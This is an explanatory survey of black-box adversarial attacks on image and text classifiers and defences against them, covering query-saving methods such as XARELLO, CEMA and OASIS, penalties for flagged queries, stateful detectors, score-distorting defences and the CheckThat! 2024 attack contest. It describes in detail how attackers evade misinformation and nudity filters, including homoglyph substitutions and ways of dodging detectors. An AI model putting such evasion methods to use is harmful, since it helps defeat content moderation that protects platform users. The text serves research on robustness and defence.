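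Surrogates can also save queries in text attacks. *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) trains a surrogate on texts from a similar domain and uses it to estimate which words matter, so the attacker needs no queries to rank them.

An attacker can also learn from earlier attacks on the same victim. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) argues that even unsuccessful queries contain information that can help later attacks. In *Know Thine Enemy*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) present XARELLO, a program that learns from each attempt which replacements are likely to fool a particular classifier.

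XARELLO uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. An action replaces one token (here a word or part of a word) with one of 20 substitutes proposed by BERT. The reward is 1 if the victim's decision changes. Otherwise it is the fall in the victim's probability for the original class, so a replacement that lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.70 earns 0.20. A neural network learns to predict the value Q of each replacement a in a text s:

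Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the text after the replacement, and the maximum covers all possible next replacements. The factor γ gives later rewards less weight. Because later rewards still count, the network can favour a replacement that achieves little by itself but makes a later one succeed.

During training, XARELLO makes five attempts on each text, with up to five replacements per attempt, and goes through the collection 20 times. When XARELLO attacks new texts, its network no longer changes, and it always makes the replacement with the highest predicted value. The first attempts allow only a few replacements and later ones allow more, for a total of up to 200 on a short text.

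The table shows the mean number of queries against BERT classifiers, with BODEGA scores in brackets. These tests did not have the 50-query limit used for TREPAT.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | XARELLO, untrained | XARELLO, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 80.2 (0.429) | 89.8 (0.360) | 30.2 (0.512) |
| Fact checking | 146.7 (0.535) | 74.1 (0.559) | 7.4 (0.773) |
| Rumours | 774.3 (0.181) | 763.5 (0.145) | 631.7 (0.227) |
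| News articles | 648.4 (0.601) | 599.8 (0.340) | 564.4 (0.341) |

In fact checking, the attack needed a tenth of the queries after training and changed the classifier's decision for 99.5% of texts. On news articles, training barely improved the BODEGA score. A text of 512 tokens allows more than 10,000 first replacements, and the short training attempts rarely changed enough of a long article to succeed.

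These averages leave out the queries used in training. With 3,200 training texts, five attempts per text and 20 passes, training takes at least 320,000 queries, and up to 1.6 million if every attempt uses all five replacements. In fact checking, trained XARELLO saves about 139 queries per text compared with BERT-ATTACK, so an attacker would have to attack about 2,300 to 11,500 texts to save as many queries as the training used.

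A single account that posts 100 times a day would take almost nine years to send 320,000 queries, but an organisation with 1,000 accounts could send them in just over three days. Przybyła and colleagues have such organisations in mind, citing Russia's Internet Research Agency as an example. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), which attacks misinformation detectors by rewriting claims, rejects reinforcement learning because it needs many queries and frequent, informative rewards. An attacker who saw only labels would get no reward until the decision changed.

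The training may also lose its value when the platform updates its classifier. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge this, but they trained and tested each version of XARELLO on the same unchanged classifier, so their results do not show how quickly the advantage would disappear. Training on a surrogate would avoid the initial queries, but they state that adversarial examples work only on the model they were made for. The transfer results for images and for the film-review dictionary do not support a claim that strong.

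The learned replacements are often unnatural. In 67 altered propaganda texts, XARELLO relied heavily on replacing parts of words, which turned "vocations" into "vassations" and "hypocritically" into "hypoclipically". A hurried reader might miss the second change, but many of the altered sentences were ungrammatical.

### Training a substitute with 100 queries

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries*, train a substitute with far fewer queries. Their attack, CEMA, is designed for victims that perform several tasks on the same text, such as classifying and translating it, and return only the final outputs. It works as follows:

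1. Send about 100 texts to the victim and collect its outputs. These can be the texts the attacker wants to alter.
2. Turn each text and its outputs into embeddings, join them into one list of numbers, and sort these lists into two clusters.
3. Train a classifier to predict which cluster a text belongs to. This classifier is the substitute.
4. Run several ordinary text attacks on the substitute and discard results that are not similar enough to the original.
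5. Train more substitutes, each on a random 80% of the texts, and choose the altered text that fools the most substitutes.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with pictures of birds and cats. Suppose a victim model predicts whether the animal is a mammal, whether it can fly and how many legs it has. A change that makes a substitute model classify a cat as a bird may also change all three predictions, even though the substitute was never trained on those tasks.

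The method will probably fail when the clusters are mostly unrelated to the victim's decision. For example, factual claims might fall into one cluster about sport and another about films, while the victim's label depends on a name or a date. Fooling the substitute would then mean making a claim about sport look like one about films, which might not change the victim's label.

With 10 queries, CEMA had an average success rate of 43.0% on classification. Its average on ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 was 36.2%. The query counts are totals for training the substitute, not limits per text, so they are much lower than they first appear. If the victim model is updated, an attacker could train a new CEMA substitute with another 100 queries, while retraining XARELLO would take hundreds of thousands.

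Wang and colleagues prove that making more altered versions raises the chance that at least one fools the victim. But CEMA selects only one, so the extra versions help only if the substitutes pick one that works. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) also trains its surrogate on clusters of the victim's outputs.

### Attacking the easiest inputs first

An attacker with a total budget for many inputs, rather than a limit per input, has to decide which inputs are worth the queries. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has 40 photographs and 2,000 queries. Half of the photographs take 100 queries each to attack, and the other half take 300 each.

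| Order | Easy images | Hard images | Queries used | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard in turn | 5 | 5 | 5 × 100 + 5 × 300 = 2,000 | 10 |
| Easy images first | 20 | 0 | 20 × 100 = 2,000 | 20 |

Attacking the easy images first doubles the number of successes. A real attacker has to predict which images are easy. If a quarter of those chosen turn out to be hard, an attack takes 150 queries on average and the budget allows about 13 successes.

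*Hybrid Batch Attacks* makes this prediction in two phases. In the first, the attacker uses the surrogates to prepare an altered version of every image, then sends each version to the victim once. The versions that fool the most surrogates go first, and ties go to the version that needed fewer PGD steps.

The second phase searches for adversarial examples for the remaining images. It uses the scores the victim has already returned to rank them by the loss

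l(x′, t) = max log f_k(x′) − log f_t(x′) over all classes k ≠ t,

where t is the target class. An image that scores 0.60 for its leading class and 0.20 for the target has a loss of 1.1. If the target's score is only 0.01, the loss is 4.1, and the image goes later in the order. For untargeted attacks, the ranking uses the margin loss of the log scores.

Suya and colleagues tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and an adversarially trained victim model, using untargeted attacks and undefended surrogates. The comparison attack went through the images in random order, staying with each one until it succeeded or reached 4,000 queries. The last column is for an attacker who knows in advance how many queries each image will take.

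| Successes wanted | Random order | Two phases | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24,054 queries | 20 queries | 10 queries |
| 50 | 125,327 queries | 218 queries | 50 queries |
| 100 | 251,917 queries | 826 queries | 108 queries |

Most of this saving comes from trying every transfer before starting any search. If the attacker sends the surrogates' images in random order, ten successes take about 101 queries. Ranking the images reduces this to 20.

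The comparison attack also wastes queries on images where it never succeeds. It failed on about 35% of the 1,000 images after using the full 4,000 queries on each, and these failures account for roughly 84% of all queries used. A lower limit per image would have avoided much of this waste without ranking the images.

Ranking matters more once the attacker has found the images that transfer immediately, about 101 in this case. To find ten more adversarial examples, the attacker needed 1,248 queries when ranking the remaining images by the victim's scores, 3,465 when ranking them by PGD steps, and 26,336 when trying them in random order.

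The method saved less on ImageNet, where only about three of 100 images transferred. Getting ten successes took 78,844 queries with the two-phase method and 285,855 in random order. The first success took 28 queries. Trying the 100 transfers in random order would take about 25 queries on average to find one of the three that worked, so the ranking did not help find the first one.

Without surrogates, the attacker can still rank images by the victim's scores, but this takes one query per image. On CIFAR-10, ten successes took 1,070 queries, of which 1,000 were used to score the images, so the method doesn't help an attacker who can send only 500. On ImageNet, it took more queries than attacking images in random order to find the first adversarial example (32,490 against 22,178), but fewer than half as many to find five.

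All these savings require an attacker who is free to choose the inputs, such as someone who needs any ten altered photographs to pass a filter and can skip the difficult ones. Ranking images does not help an attacker who needs one particular photograph to pass, and it saves no queries in total for one who must alter every image. In the invented example, altering all 40 photographs takes 8,000 queries in any order. A high success rate on inputs the attacker has chosen is therefore poor evidence of how easily an attacker could alter a given input.

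### Dividing one budget among several attacks

Even with a single input, an attacker can improve the odds by trying several attacks, since one may succeed on a text where another fails. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) combined text attacks by hand. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) instead searches for a good order for running label-only attacks under one shared budget.

OASIS runs up to three attacks in sequence on each text, with a shared budget of 1,000 queries. If an attack finds a text that changes the label, OASIS accepts it only if at most 10% of the words have changed and its similarity to the original is at least 0.9. If the attack finds no such text or OASIS rejects it, the next attack starts again from the original text with the remaining queries.

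Chen and colleagues choose the order once, using a BERT classifier of their own and 100 film-review sentences. A genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, combines and changes chains, looking for those with a high success rate and few altered words. It keeps the chains that no other chain beats on both measures. A second method, TOPSIS, then chooses a compromise among these by calculating

closeness = d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻).

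Here d⁺ is the distance from an ideal chain that combines the best values found for both measures, and d⁻ is the distance from a chain that combines the worst. The chain with the highest closeness ran HQAAttack first, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. HQAAttack is the same method as HQA-Attack in the comparison with LBA, VIWHard uses a surrogate to find important words, and TextHacker learns from its earlier changes.

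Seven attacks allow only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 chains of three, though the paper calls testing them all impractical. Because each attack starts from the original text, an attacker could run all seven once on the 100 sentences, record the queries they used, and work out most of the chains' results from the records. This would take at most 700,000 queries, all sent to the attacker's own model. The results would be approximate for attacks that behave differently when fewer queries remain.

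Chen and colleagues then used the same chain in 20 tests, covering five victim models and four datasets. The chain beat the best single attack in every test, by 0.3 to 15.8 percentage points, with a median of 3.3. The table gives five of the results.

| Victim and texts | Best single attack | OASIS | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, film reviews | 36.5% (HQAAttack, LeapAttack) | 52.3% | 15.8 |
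| WordLSTM, news topics | 42.2% (HQAAttack) | 42.5% | 0.3 |
| DistilBERT, Yahoo questions | 55.6% (HQAAttack) | 61.2% | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5, not fine-tuned, news topics | 53.6% (LimeAttack) | 60.4% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned, Yahoo questions | 55.8% (HQAAttack) | 56.5% | 0.7 |

Combining attacks can matter more than optimising their order. In the test with the largest gain, one of OpenFact's hand-made combinations already had a success rate of 48.2%, 11.7 points above the best single attack.

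A chain also protects against choosing the wrong attack. HQAAttack was the best single attack, or tied for best, in 13 of the 20 tests. But against the language model Qwen2.5, used without fine-tuning, it never succeeded on more than 19.3% of texts, while OASIS succeeded on 40.1% to 60.4%.

One result casts doubt on the smaller gains. Chen and colleagues tested a chain of the three attacks that had done best individually on their own model, starting with HQAAttack. Against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on Yahoo questions, the chain succeeded on 49.5% of texts and HQAAttack alone on 55.8%. The first attack in a chain has the full budget, so adding attacks after it should not lower the success rate. The paper does not explain the difference, which is larger than the gain in most of the 20 tests.

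The benefit of a chain also depends on having enough queries for the later attacks. In tests on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, OASIS stayed ahead at every budget from 100 to 900 queries, but its lead was clearer at larger budgets. Chen and colleagues did not test the 50-query limit used for TREPAT. The similarity limits also did not guarantee natural text, since one accepted film review contained the words "coldly are now two signs".

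## When the defender watches or blurs the answers

A plain cap on queries applies equally to attackers and ordinary users. A service can hinder attackers more than ordinary users by penalising queries that its filter rejects, looking for runs of near-identical inputs, or distorting the confidence scores it returns.

### Queries that cost more than others

A platform that filters nudity may restrict or close an account that keeps uploading it. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) therefore argued in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that researchers should count flagged queries separately. A query is flagged if the filter rejects it, even if the image is harmless.

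They tested label-only attacks on ResNet-50, treating the original class as the prohibited one. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach an L2 distance of 10 or, for RayS, an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255.

| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

The classifier flags about half of HopSkipJump's queries because they fall on both sides of the decision boundary. Score-based attacks do worse because they usually start from the original input, so nearly every query before the first success is flagged. If TREPAT tried to get a banned post past a filter, the filter could reject most of its 50 queries.

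Debenedetti and colleagues used published platform rules to estimate that a flagged query counts 1,000 to 10,000 times as much against an attacker as a harmless one. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users upload 1,000 photos to an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day, far more than the 10 to 100 that Przybyła and colleagues assumed for social media.

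Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, express the attacker's cost as

total cost = c* × (flagged queries) + (other queries),

where c* is the cost of a flagged query relative to a harmless one. With c* = 1, this is the ordinary query count.

Results from a commercial nudity detector show how much c* matters. Debenedetti and colleagues compared RayS with a cautious version that approaches the boundary from the harmless side. Both attacks reached a median ℓ∞ distance of 32/255, a noticeable change.

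| Attack | Flagged | Other | Cost, c* = 1 | Cost, c* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 172 | 53 | 225 | 17,253 |
| Cautious RayS | 79 | 232 | 311 | 8,132 |

The cautious version sends more queries overall, but when each flagged query counts as much as 100 others, its weighted total is less than half that of the other version. Its weighted total is lower whenever c* is above about 1.9.

### Where a cost-aware search probes

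When a label-only attack finds the boundary by binary search, the filter flags about half of the queries. Debenedetti and colleagues instead start at an altered image that the filter accepts and move towards the original in small steps, stopping at the first flagged query. A two-stage version takes large steps first, then goes back over the last large step in small ones.

Salmani and colleagues choose the step size from the cost ratio, c*. Their search tests a point 1/(c* + 1) of the way from the accepted end to the rejected end, then repeats this on whichever part still contains the boundary. This is a binary search when c* = 1, but when c* = 100 each test moves only about 1% of the remaining distance.

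The table gives the average costs for an invented line with 1,000 equally likely boundary positions and c* = 100.

| Search | Flagged queries | Other queries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 5 | 5 | About 500 |
| One small step at a time | 1 | 500 | About 600 |
| Large steps, then small | 2 | 31 | About 230 |
| Steps set by the cost ratio | 1.7 | 87 | About 260 |

In this example, minimising flagged queries alone is a mistake because taking one small step at a time costs more than binary search. The rule based on the cost ratio halves the cost of binary search, but the older two-stage method does slightly better.

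HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to estimate a direction, so changing those probes gives the larger reduction in flagged queries. Salmani and colleagues move the centre of the probes away from the original, further into the accepted region. This reduces the number of flagged probes, and they give each flagged probe more weight so that the flagged and unflagged groups still count equally.

With c* = 100, a hundred probes split evenly across the boundary have a total cost of 5,050. If only a tenth are flagged, the attacker can send 463 probes for the same total cost. Each is less informative, because the attacker can usually guess the answer in advance. A probe is worth about 54% as much under Salmani and colleagues' formula for a flat boundary, so the 463 probes are as useful as 249 evenly split ones.

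They tested these changes on ViT-B/32, an image classifier, with c* = 100. Together, the changes reduced HopSkipJump's median L2 distance from 4.21 to 2.06 at a total cost of 150,000. Changing only the boundary search reduced it to 3.88, and changing only the probes reduced it to 2.19.

Penalties still protect the model when the attacker's budget is small. A total budget of 15,000 allows at most 150 flagged queries. With that budget, the original HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 63.1, and the modified version reached 25.3. The best modified attack, SurFree, reached 9.7, nearly twice the limit of 5 used in earlier tests of score-based attacks.

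The results depend on c*, which an outsider can only estimate. The formula also gives every flagged query the same weight, although a platform that counts violations may ignore the first and close the account after the tenth. Harmless queries can use up accounts too. An earlier attack designed to avoid flagged queries sends about a million harmless ones for every 100 flagged. Salmani and colleagues calculate that on X (formerly Twitter), with a limit of ten violations per account, the flagged queries would use up 10 accounts and the harmless ones about 400.

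### Comparing each query with earlier ones

An attacker who replaces flagged queries with harmless ones sends even more near-identical images. A service that stores past queries can look for this pattern without judging whether any single image is prohibited, an approach called stateful detection.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) propose a detector that keeps a separate history of each account's queries. A small neural network turns each 32 × 32 image into 256 numbers. It is trained to give similar numbers to slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copies of the same image. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier ones and averages their distances from it. If the average is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack and clears the history, and the service can close the account.

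They tested the detector on two targeted label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05.

| Attack | Mean queries | Mean detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, label-only version | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |

The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it caught both attacks almost as soon as it could. Both attacks still succeeded on every image because the experiment counted detections without stopping the search. If each detection closes an account, one adversarial example from the Boundary Attack requires about 288 accounts. At the same detection rate, a more efficient attack that used 1,000 queries would require about 20.

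*Blacklight* (2020) criticises this design for clearing the history after each detection, which lets most of an attack's queries through, and notes that it had worked only on small images. The Blacklight detector uses fingerprints instead of a neural network. It first rounds the pixel values to remove small differences. If it rounded to the nearest 50, for example, values of 103 and 108 would both become 100. It then converts the rounded values into a set of short codes called hashes. Identical data always give the same hash, so two nearly identical images share many hashes.

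Blacklight compares each new query's hashes with a database of hashes from earlier queries and flags the query if enough match. The database covers all accounts, so spreading an attack over many accounts does not hide the similarity. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. Later work found these detectors weaker than first reported.

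False alarms limit how strict a similarity threshold can be. Chen and colleagues set theirs so that 0.1% of the training images would trigger an alarm if someone sent them all in random order. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless queries a day would raise 1,000 false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

Real users can also send similar images in a row. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) cites stills from a security camera, which can look almost the same for hours. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar. A shared database may cause more errors, since many people may upload the same news photograph or meme on the same day. Closing an account after a single match would therefore punish some ordinary users.

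Another detector, described in the 2026 paper, counts how often an account sends images that the classifier scores as almost equally likely to belong to two classes. Attackers send many such images because they search near the decision boundary. This method does not rely on similarity, so clear security-camera stills should not trigger it. But an attacker who has sent enough near-boundary images to be noticed may already be close to an adversarial example.

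### Scores that mislead the search

A defender can also change what an attacker learns from each answer. The Square attack keeps a change only if it lowers the margin between the original class and its closest rival. If the service misreports this margin, the attacker may discard good changes and keep bad ones. The service can misreport the margin without changing which class scores highest.

An earlier defence called AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) divides the possible margins into intervals. In its linear version, the reported margin rises within each interval as the true margin falls, so the attacker's improvements look like setbacks. This works only until the attacker notices the reversal and starts accepting changes that raise the reported margin.

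Dashed Line Defense (DLD), the method of Fu and colleagues, mixes correct and reversed directions. It divides the margins into intervals of length τ and each interval into narrow slices. For a true margin that lies r above the start b of its interval, the reported margin is

- b + hτ + (1 − h)r in every other slice (the upper branch),
- b + hτ − hr in the slices between them (the lower branch).

As the true margin shrinks, the reported margin shrinks on the upper branch and grows on the lower branch. Fu and colleagues use τ = 6, h = 0.3 and slices that each cover 2% of an interval. The table applies these settings to invented candidates in the interval from 0 to 6.

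| Image | True margin | Reported margin | Decision of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image | 2.94 | 3.86 | |
| Candidate A | 2.82 | 0.95 | Accept |
| Candidate B | 2.70 | 3.69 | Reject |
| Candidate C | 1.38 | 1.39 | Reject |

After accepting A, the search rejects every better image with a true margin between 0 and 2.82, because the reported margin for each is above 0.95. It can progress only by finding an image that fools the victim in a single step.

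### Results against adaptive attacks

Fu and colleagues tested four versions of the Square attack, three of them adapted to misleading scores. The table shows how often WideResNet-50 still classified images correctly after up to 2,500 queries, with ε = 0.05. RND, an older defence, adds random noise to each input before the model classifies it.

| Rule for accepting a candidate | No defence | RND, stronger noise | AAA, linear | DLD |
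|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if the reported margin falls | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Also accept half of the worse ones | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Accept worse ones with a changing probability | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| Reverse direction when progress stalls | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| **Lowest accuracy** | **1.6%** | **53.1%** | **22.2%** | **60.9%** |

AAA slightly outperformed DLD under the first three rules but failed badly when the search could reverse direction. DLD's lowest accuracy was higher than that of any other defence in the table, as it was on RegNet-Y (66.3%) and MaxViT-T (81.4%). On images that WideResNet-50 classified correctly without a defence, RND lowered its accuracy to 95.8%, while DLD changed no decisions.

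The rule that worked best against DLD is a poor attack in general, since it left even the undefended model with 58.1% accuracy. DLD therefore protects the model mainly by making the efficient rules fail. Fu and colleagues describe DLD's worst result as an equilibrium between attacker and defender, but this holds only for the four rules they tried. All four use the Square attack, and in none of them does the attacker know DLD's exact settings.

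Their mathematical guarantee is much more optimistic than the experiments. It says that even with unlimited queries, an attacker using the first rule succeeds with a probability of at most

p^⌊(τ − ε) / ε⌋,

where p is the chance that a margin falls on the upper branch and ε here is the largest change in margin from one step. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 0.05%. In the experiment, the attack succeeded on 27.7% of images. The guarantee assumes that every image starts with a margin of at least τ, and that the margin never changes much in one step. The Square attack's opening stripes and large squares may well violate the second assumption.

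### The cost in calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. DLD keeps the decision but can make the confidence almost meaningless. Fu and colleagues guarantee only that the reported margin differs from the true margin by at most τ.

With τ = 6, that can be a very large difference. In an invented case with two classes, the usual conversion of scores to probabilities gives these results:

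| True margin | True confidence | Reported margin | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 51% | 1.82 | 86% |
| 5.60 | 99.6% | 5.72 | 99.7% |
| 5.70 | 99.7% | 0.09 | 52% |

The last two images have almost the same true confidence, but the service would report near certainty for one and a near tie for the other. A customer who sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer would send the wrong ones.

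A smaller τ distorts the scores less but also protects less, especially against large changes to the image. The defender can also assign more of each interval to the upper branch, where the error is at most hτ, or 1.8 with these settings. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the defence weakened only when the upper branch covered more than 90% of the interval. A service whose users need only the label can avoid the calibration problem by not returning scores.

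### Attacks that each defence leaves untouched

DLD has no effect on label-only attacks, because it never changes the label. Penalties for flagged queries do not help a service that labels ordinary photographs, because none of its classes are prohibited. They also do little against an attacker who succeeds before reaching the violation limit.

Similarity detection misses attacks that end before it has enough queries to compare. Chen and colleagues' detector cannot report anything in an account's first 50 queries. The Square attack and the scene-editing attack ASA often succeed before then. Neither detection nor account penalties work when the model runs on the attacker's own hardware.

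None of the three defences stops an adversarial example that transfers from a surrogate on the first try, because the attacker does not need to search for one by repeatedly querying the victim model. Chen and colleagues therefore combine their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the victim on adversarial examples made with other models.

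## A text contest in which people reversed the ranking

Account penalties, detectors and misleading scores make queries harder to make or less useful to an attacker. In InCrediblAE, a 2024 contest, queries were free and unlimited. Six teams altered texts to change the decisions of misinformation classifiers, and the organisers ranked the teams by BODEGA score. When people judged whether a sample of the altered texts had kept their meaning, the top two teams by BODEGA score came last.

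### Fifteen settings and no query limit

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest's rules and results. Four of the five tasks were the ones used to test BERT-ATTACK and TREPAT: propaganda, fact checking, rumours and hyperpartisan news. In the fifth, which was new, classifiers decide whether a tweet supports a known false claim about COVID-19, such as the claim that N95 masks block few virus particles.

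Each of the five tasks had three victim models. Two were the familiar BiLSTM and BERT classifiers. The organisers revealed the third, a "surprise" model, a week before the deadline. It was a RoBERTa classifier that they had adversarially trained on successful BERT-ATTACK examples. A team's final score was its average BODEGA score over all 15 combinations of task and victim. The tasks had 2,231 texts between them, so each team had to carry out 6,693 attacks.

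The teams knew more than most black-box attackers. They saw the victim models' confidence scores and, according to He, Song and Massey (2024) in *Palöri at CheckThat! 2024 Shared Task 6*, also had the training data, the models' general design and the scoring method. The organisers asked how many queries each submission used, but this number did not affect the score. Both He and colleagues and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (team TextTrojaners) write that they could query the models as often as they liked.

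### What the teams built

OpenFact, TextTrojaners and Palöri replaced words. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* describes the winning entry, which ran several existing attacks in sequence on some tasks. For fact checking it used CLARE, a program that can also insert words or merge two neighbouring words into one. TextTrojaners used BeamAttack, which makes its final choice by BLEURT rating. The contest score also used BLEURT, so this step selected directly for a higher score.

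Palöri first took substitutes from RoBERTa, but RoBERTa's suggestions for "love" in "I love you" could include "hate". The team then switched to a dictionary of words with similar embeddings, and used RoBERTa's suggestions, ranked by BLEURT, only for words missing from the dictionary. The attack could make up to 80 substitutions, or replace up to half the words in a text.

SINAI and MMU_NLP relied on homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different computer codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic forms of "a". The word looks the same to a person, but the classifier breaks it into unfamiliar pieces. *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024* (Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams, 2024) first ranks the words by importance, as BERT-ATTACK does, then tries up to 50 look-alike versions of each important word, starting with those that change the fewest characters.

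*SINAI at CheckThat! 2024* (Valle-Aguilera, Gutiérrez-Megías et al., 2024) describes a simpler search, which goes through the text from the beginning and changes one random letter in each word. The first pass tests every word separately. If that fails on a short text, a second pass keeps the earlier changes and adds to them. The team skipped the second pass on news articles and rumour threads to save time, and the attack succeeded on only 10% of the rumour threads against the surprise model. The attack also deletes single-character items such as quotation marks. The team reports that many of its successes on short texts came from deleted punctuation, so homoglyphs do not account for all of SINAI's results.

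TurQUaz combined homoglyphs with spaces inside words, as in "langu age". *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2024* (Demirok, Mergen and colleagues, 2024) uses a genetic search that keeps 20 versions of a text for up to ten generations and stops as soon as one changes the label. It ranks versions by how many changes they contain and adds a 1,000-point penalty if the label has stayed the same. As described, this rule doesn't use the victim's confidence, and neither does SINAI's search, so both attacks would work against a classifier that returned only its decision.

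TurQUaz's choice of method closely followed the scoring rule. The team also tried homoglyphs without word splitting, which averaged a BODEGA score of 0.48 over the three victims, compared with 0.49 for the combination it submitted. When the team used Llama 3 to paraphrase texts, the BERT fact-checker's decision changed in 38% of cases with an average of 2.4 queries, but the BODEGA score was only 0.07. The genetic search succeeded every time and scored 0.74, with 71 queries. A contest that penalized queries would have narrowed this gap, though the paraphrases also had a poor semantic score (0.43).

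### The leaderboard and the queries behind it

The table also includes the two older attacks that the organisers ran for reference. Its last column shows the average of the query counts published for the 15 settings.

| Rank | Entry | Main changes | BODEGA score | Mean queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenFact | Words | 0.746 | Not reported |
| 2 | TextTrojaners | Words, including deletions | 0.707 | 4,543 |
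| 3 | TurQUaz | Homoglyphs and split words | 0.486 | 221 |
| 4 | Palöri | Words | 0.478 | 464 |
| – | BERT-ATTACK | Words | 0.426 | 455 |
| 5 | MMU_NLP | Homoglyphs | 0.385 | 759 |
| 6 | SINAI | Homoglyphs and deleted punctuation | 0.351 | 196 |
| – | DeepWordBug | Characters | 0.268 | 153 |

Przybyła and colleagues observe that the new attacks improved on older ones but used more queries, hundreds or thousands per example. Of the two leading entries, only TextTrojaners provides evidence for this, because OpenFact's submission left out its query counts. TextTrojaners' averages ranged from 499 queries per text, for fact checking against the surprise model, to 15,458, for rumours against the same model. At 15,458 queries per thread, attacking all 415 rumour threads takes about 6.4 million queries, and someone posting 100 times a day would need about five months to attack one thread.

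Attacks that used fewer queries sometimes scored almost as well. On propaganda sentences classified by the BiLSTM, TurQUaz scored 0.68 with 96 queries and TextTrojaners 0.70 with 593. Five teams reported average query counts, 75 in total, and only five of these were below 50. BeamAttack, the second-place method, lost its advantage when Przybyła and colleagues later limited attacks to 50 queries per text.

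Unlimited queries also made the surprise model, which was adversarially trained, look less robust. Averaged over the five tasks, TextTrojaners succeeded on 99% of texts against the BiLSTM and 97% against the surprise model, but it needed 1,550 queries per text for the BiLSTM and 7,466 for the surprise model. TurQUaz's search stopped after a fixed number of generations, and its success rate fell from 91% against the BiLSTM to 55% against the surprise model. The organisers conclude that the surprise model was only slightly harder to attack, which is true for an attacker who can make about five times as many queries.

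### How people rated the altered texts

The organisers limited the human evaluation to fact checking against the surprise model, because small changes to a factual claim can easily alter its meaning. They drew 100 successful examples at random from each team. The raters were six organisers and six participants. One organiser and one participant compared each altered text with its original, with the differences highlighted, and chose one of three labels: the meaning is preserved, the meaning has changed, or the text makes no sense. Another organiser settled disagreements.

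In the instructions' examples, replacing "fictional setting" with "fictional background" in a description of Middle-earth preserves the meaning, but changing a name, year or place does not.

The table sets the results beside the automatic scores. The semantic score covers only successful attacks, as the human ratings do.

| Team | BODEGA score, all 15 settings | BODEGA score, same setting as raters | Semantic score, same setting | Rated as preserving the meaning |
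|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.746 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.707 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.486 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.478 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.385 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 96% |
| SINAI | 0.351 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 99% |

In the one setting that people rated, the BODEGA ranking is the reverse of the human ranking, except that TurQUaz and Palöri are swapped. The reversal therefore doesn't come from comparing one setting with an average over 15 settings.

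Failed attacks explain part of this. The BODEGA score counts a failed attack as zero, while the raters saw only successful ones. In this setting, SINAI succeeded on 50% of texts, MMU_NLP on 68%, and the other four teams on practically all. If the contest had scored only the successful texts, SINAI would have come first with about 0.88, but TextTrojaners (about 0.82) and OpenFact (about 0.80) would still have beaten MMU_NLP (0.75). Their lead on successful texts comes mostly from BLEURT.

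### Why the similarity measures missed the changes

An example from the raters' instructions shows that reversing a claim's meaning can have little effect on the automatic measures. A passage describes Carol Danvers, also known as Captain Marvel, as a character in video games and television series, and the claim to be checked is that she "is a real person". The altered version says she "is a fictional person". This takes seven single-character edits in a text of 310 characters, so the character score is 0.98.

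The semantic score is an average over sentences, and most of the text is unchanged. Suppose the scoring program splits the text into three sentences, the two unchanged ones score 1, and BLEURT gives the altered claim only 0.4. The average is then 0.80 and the BODEGA score is 0.78, close to what OpenFact and TextTrojaners achieved in this setting.

In this case, the classifier is right to change its answer, because the passage contradicts the original claim and supports the altered one. The contest counted any change of decision as a success, so an attack could earn a high score by changing a false claim into a true one.

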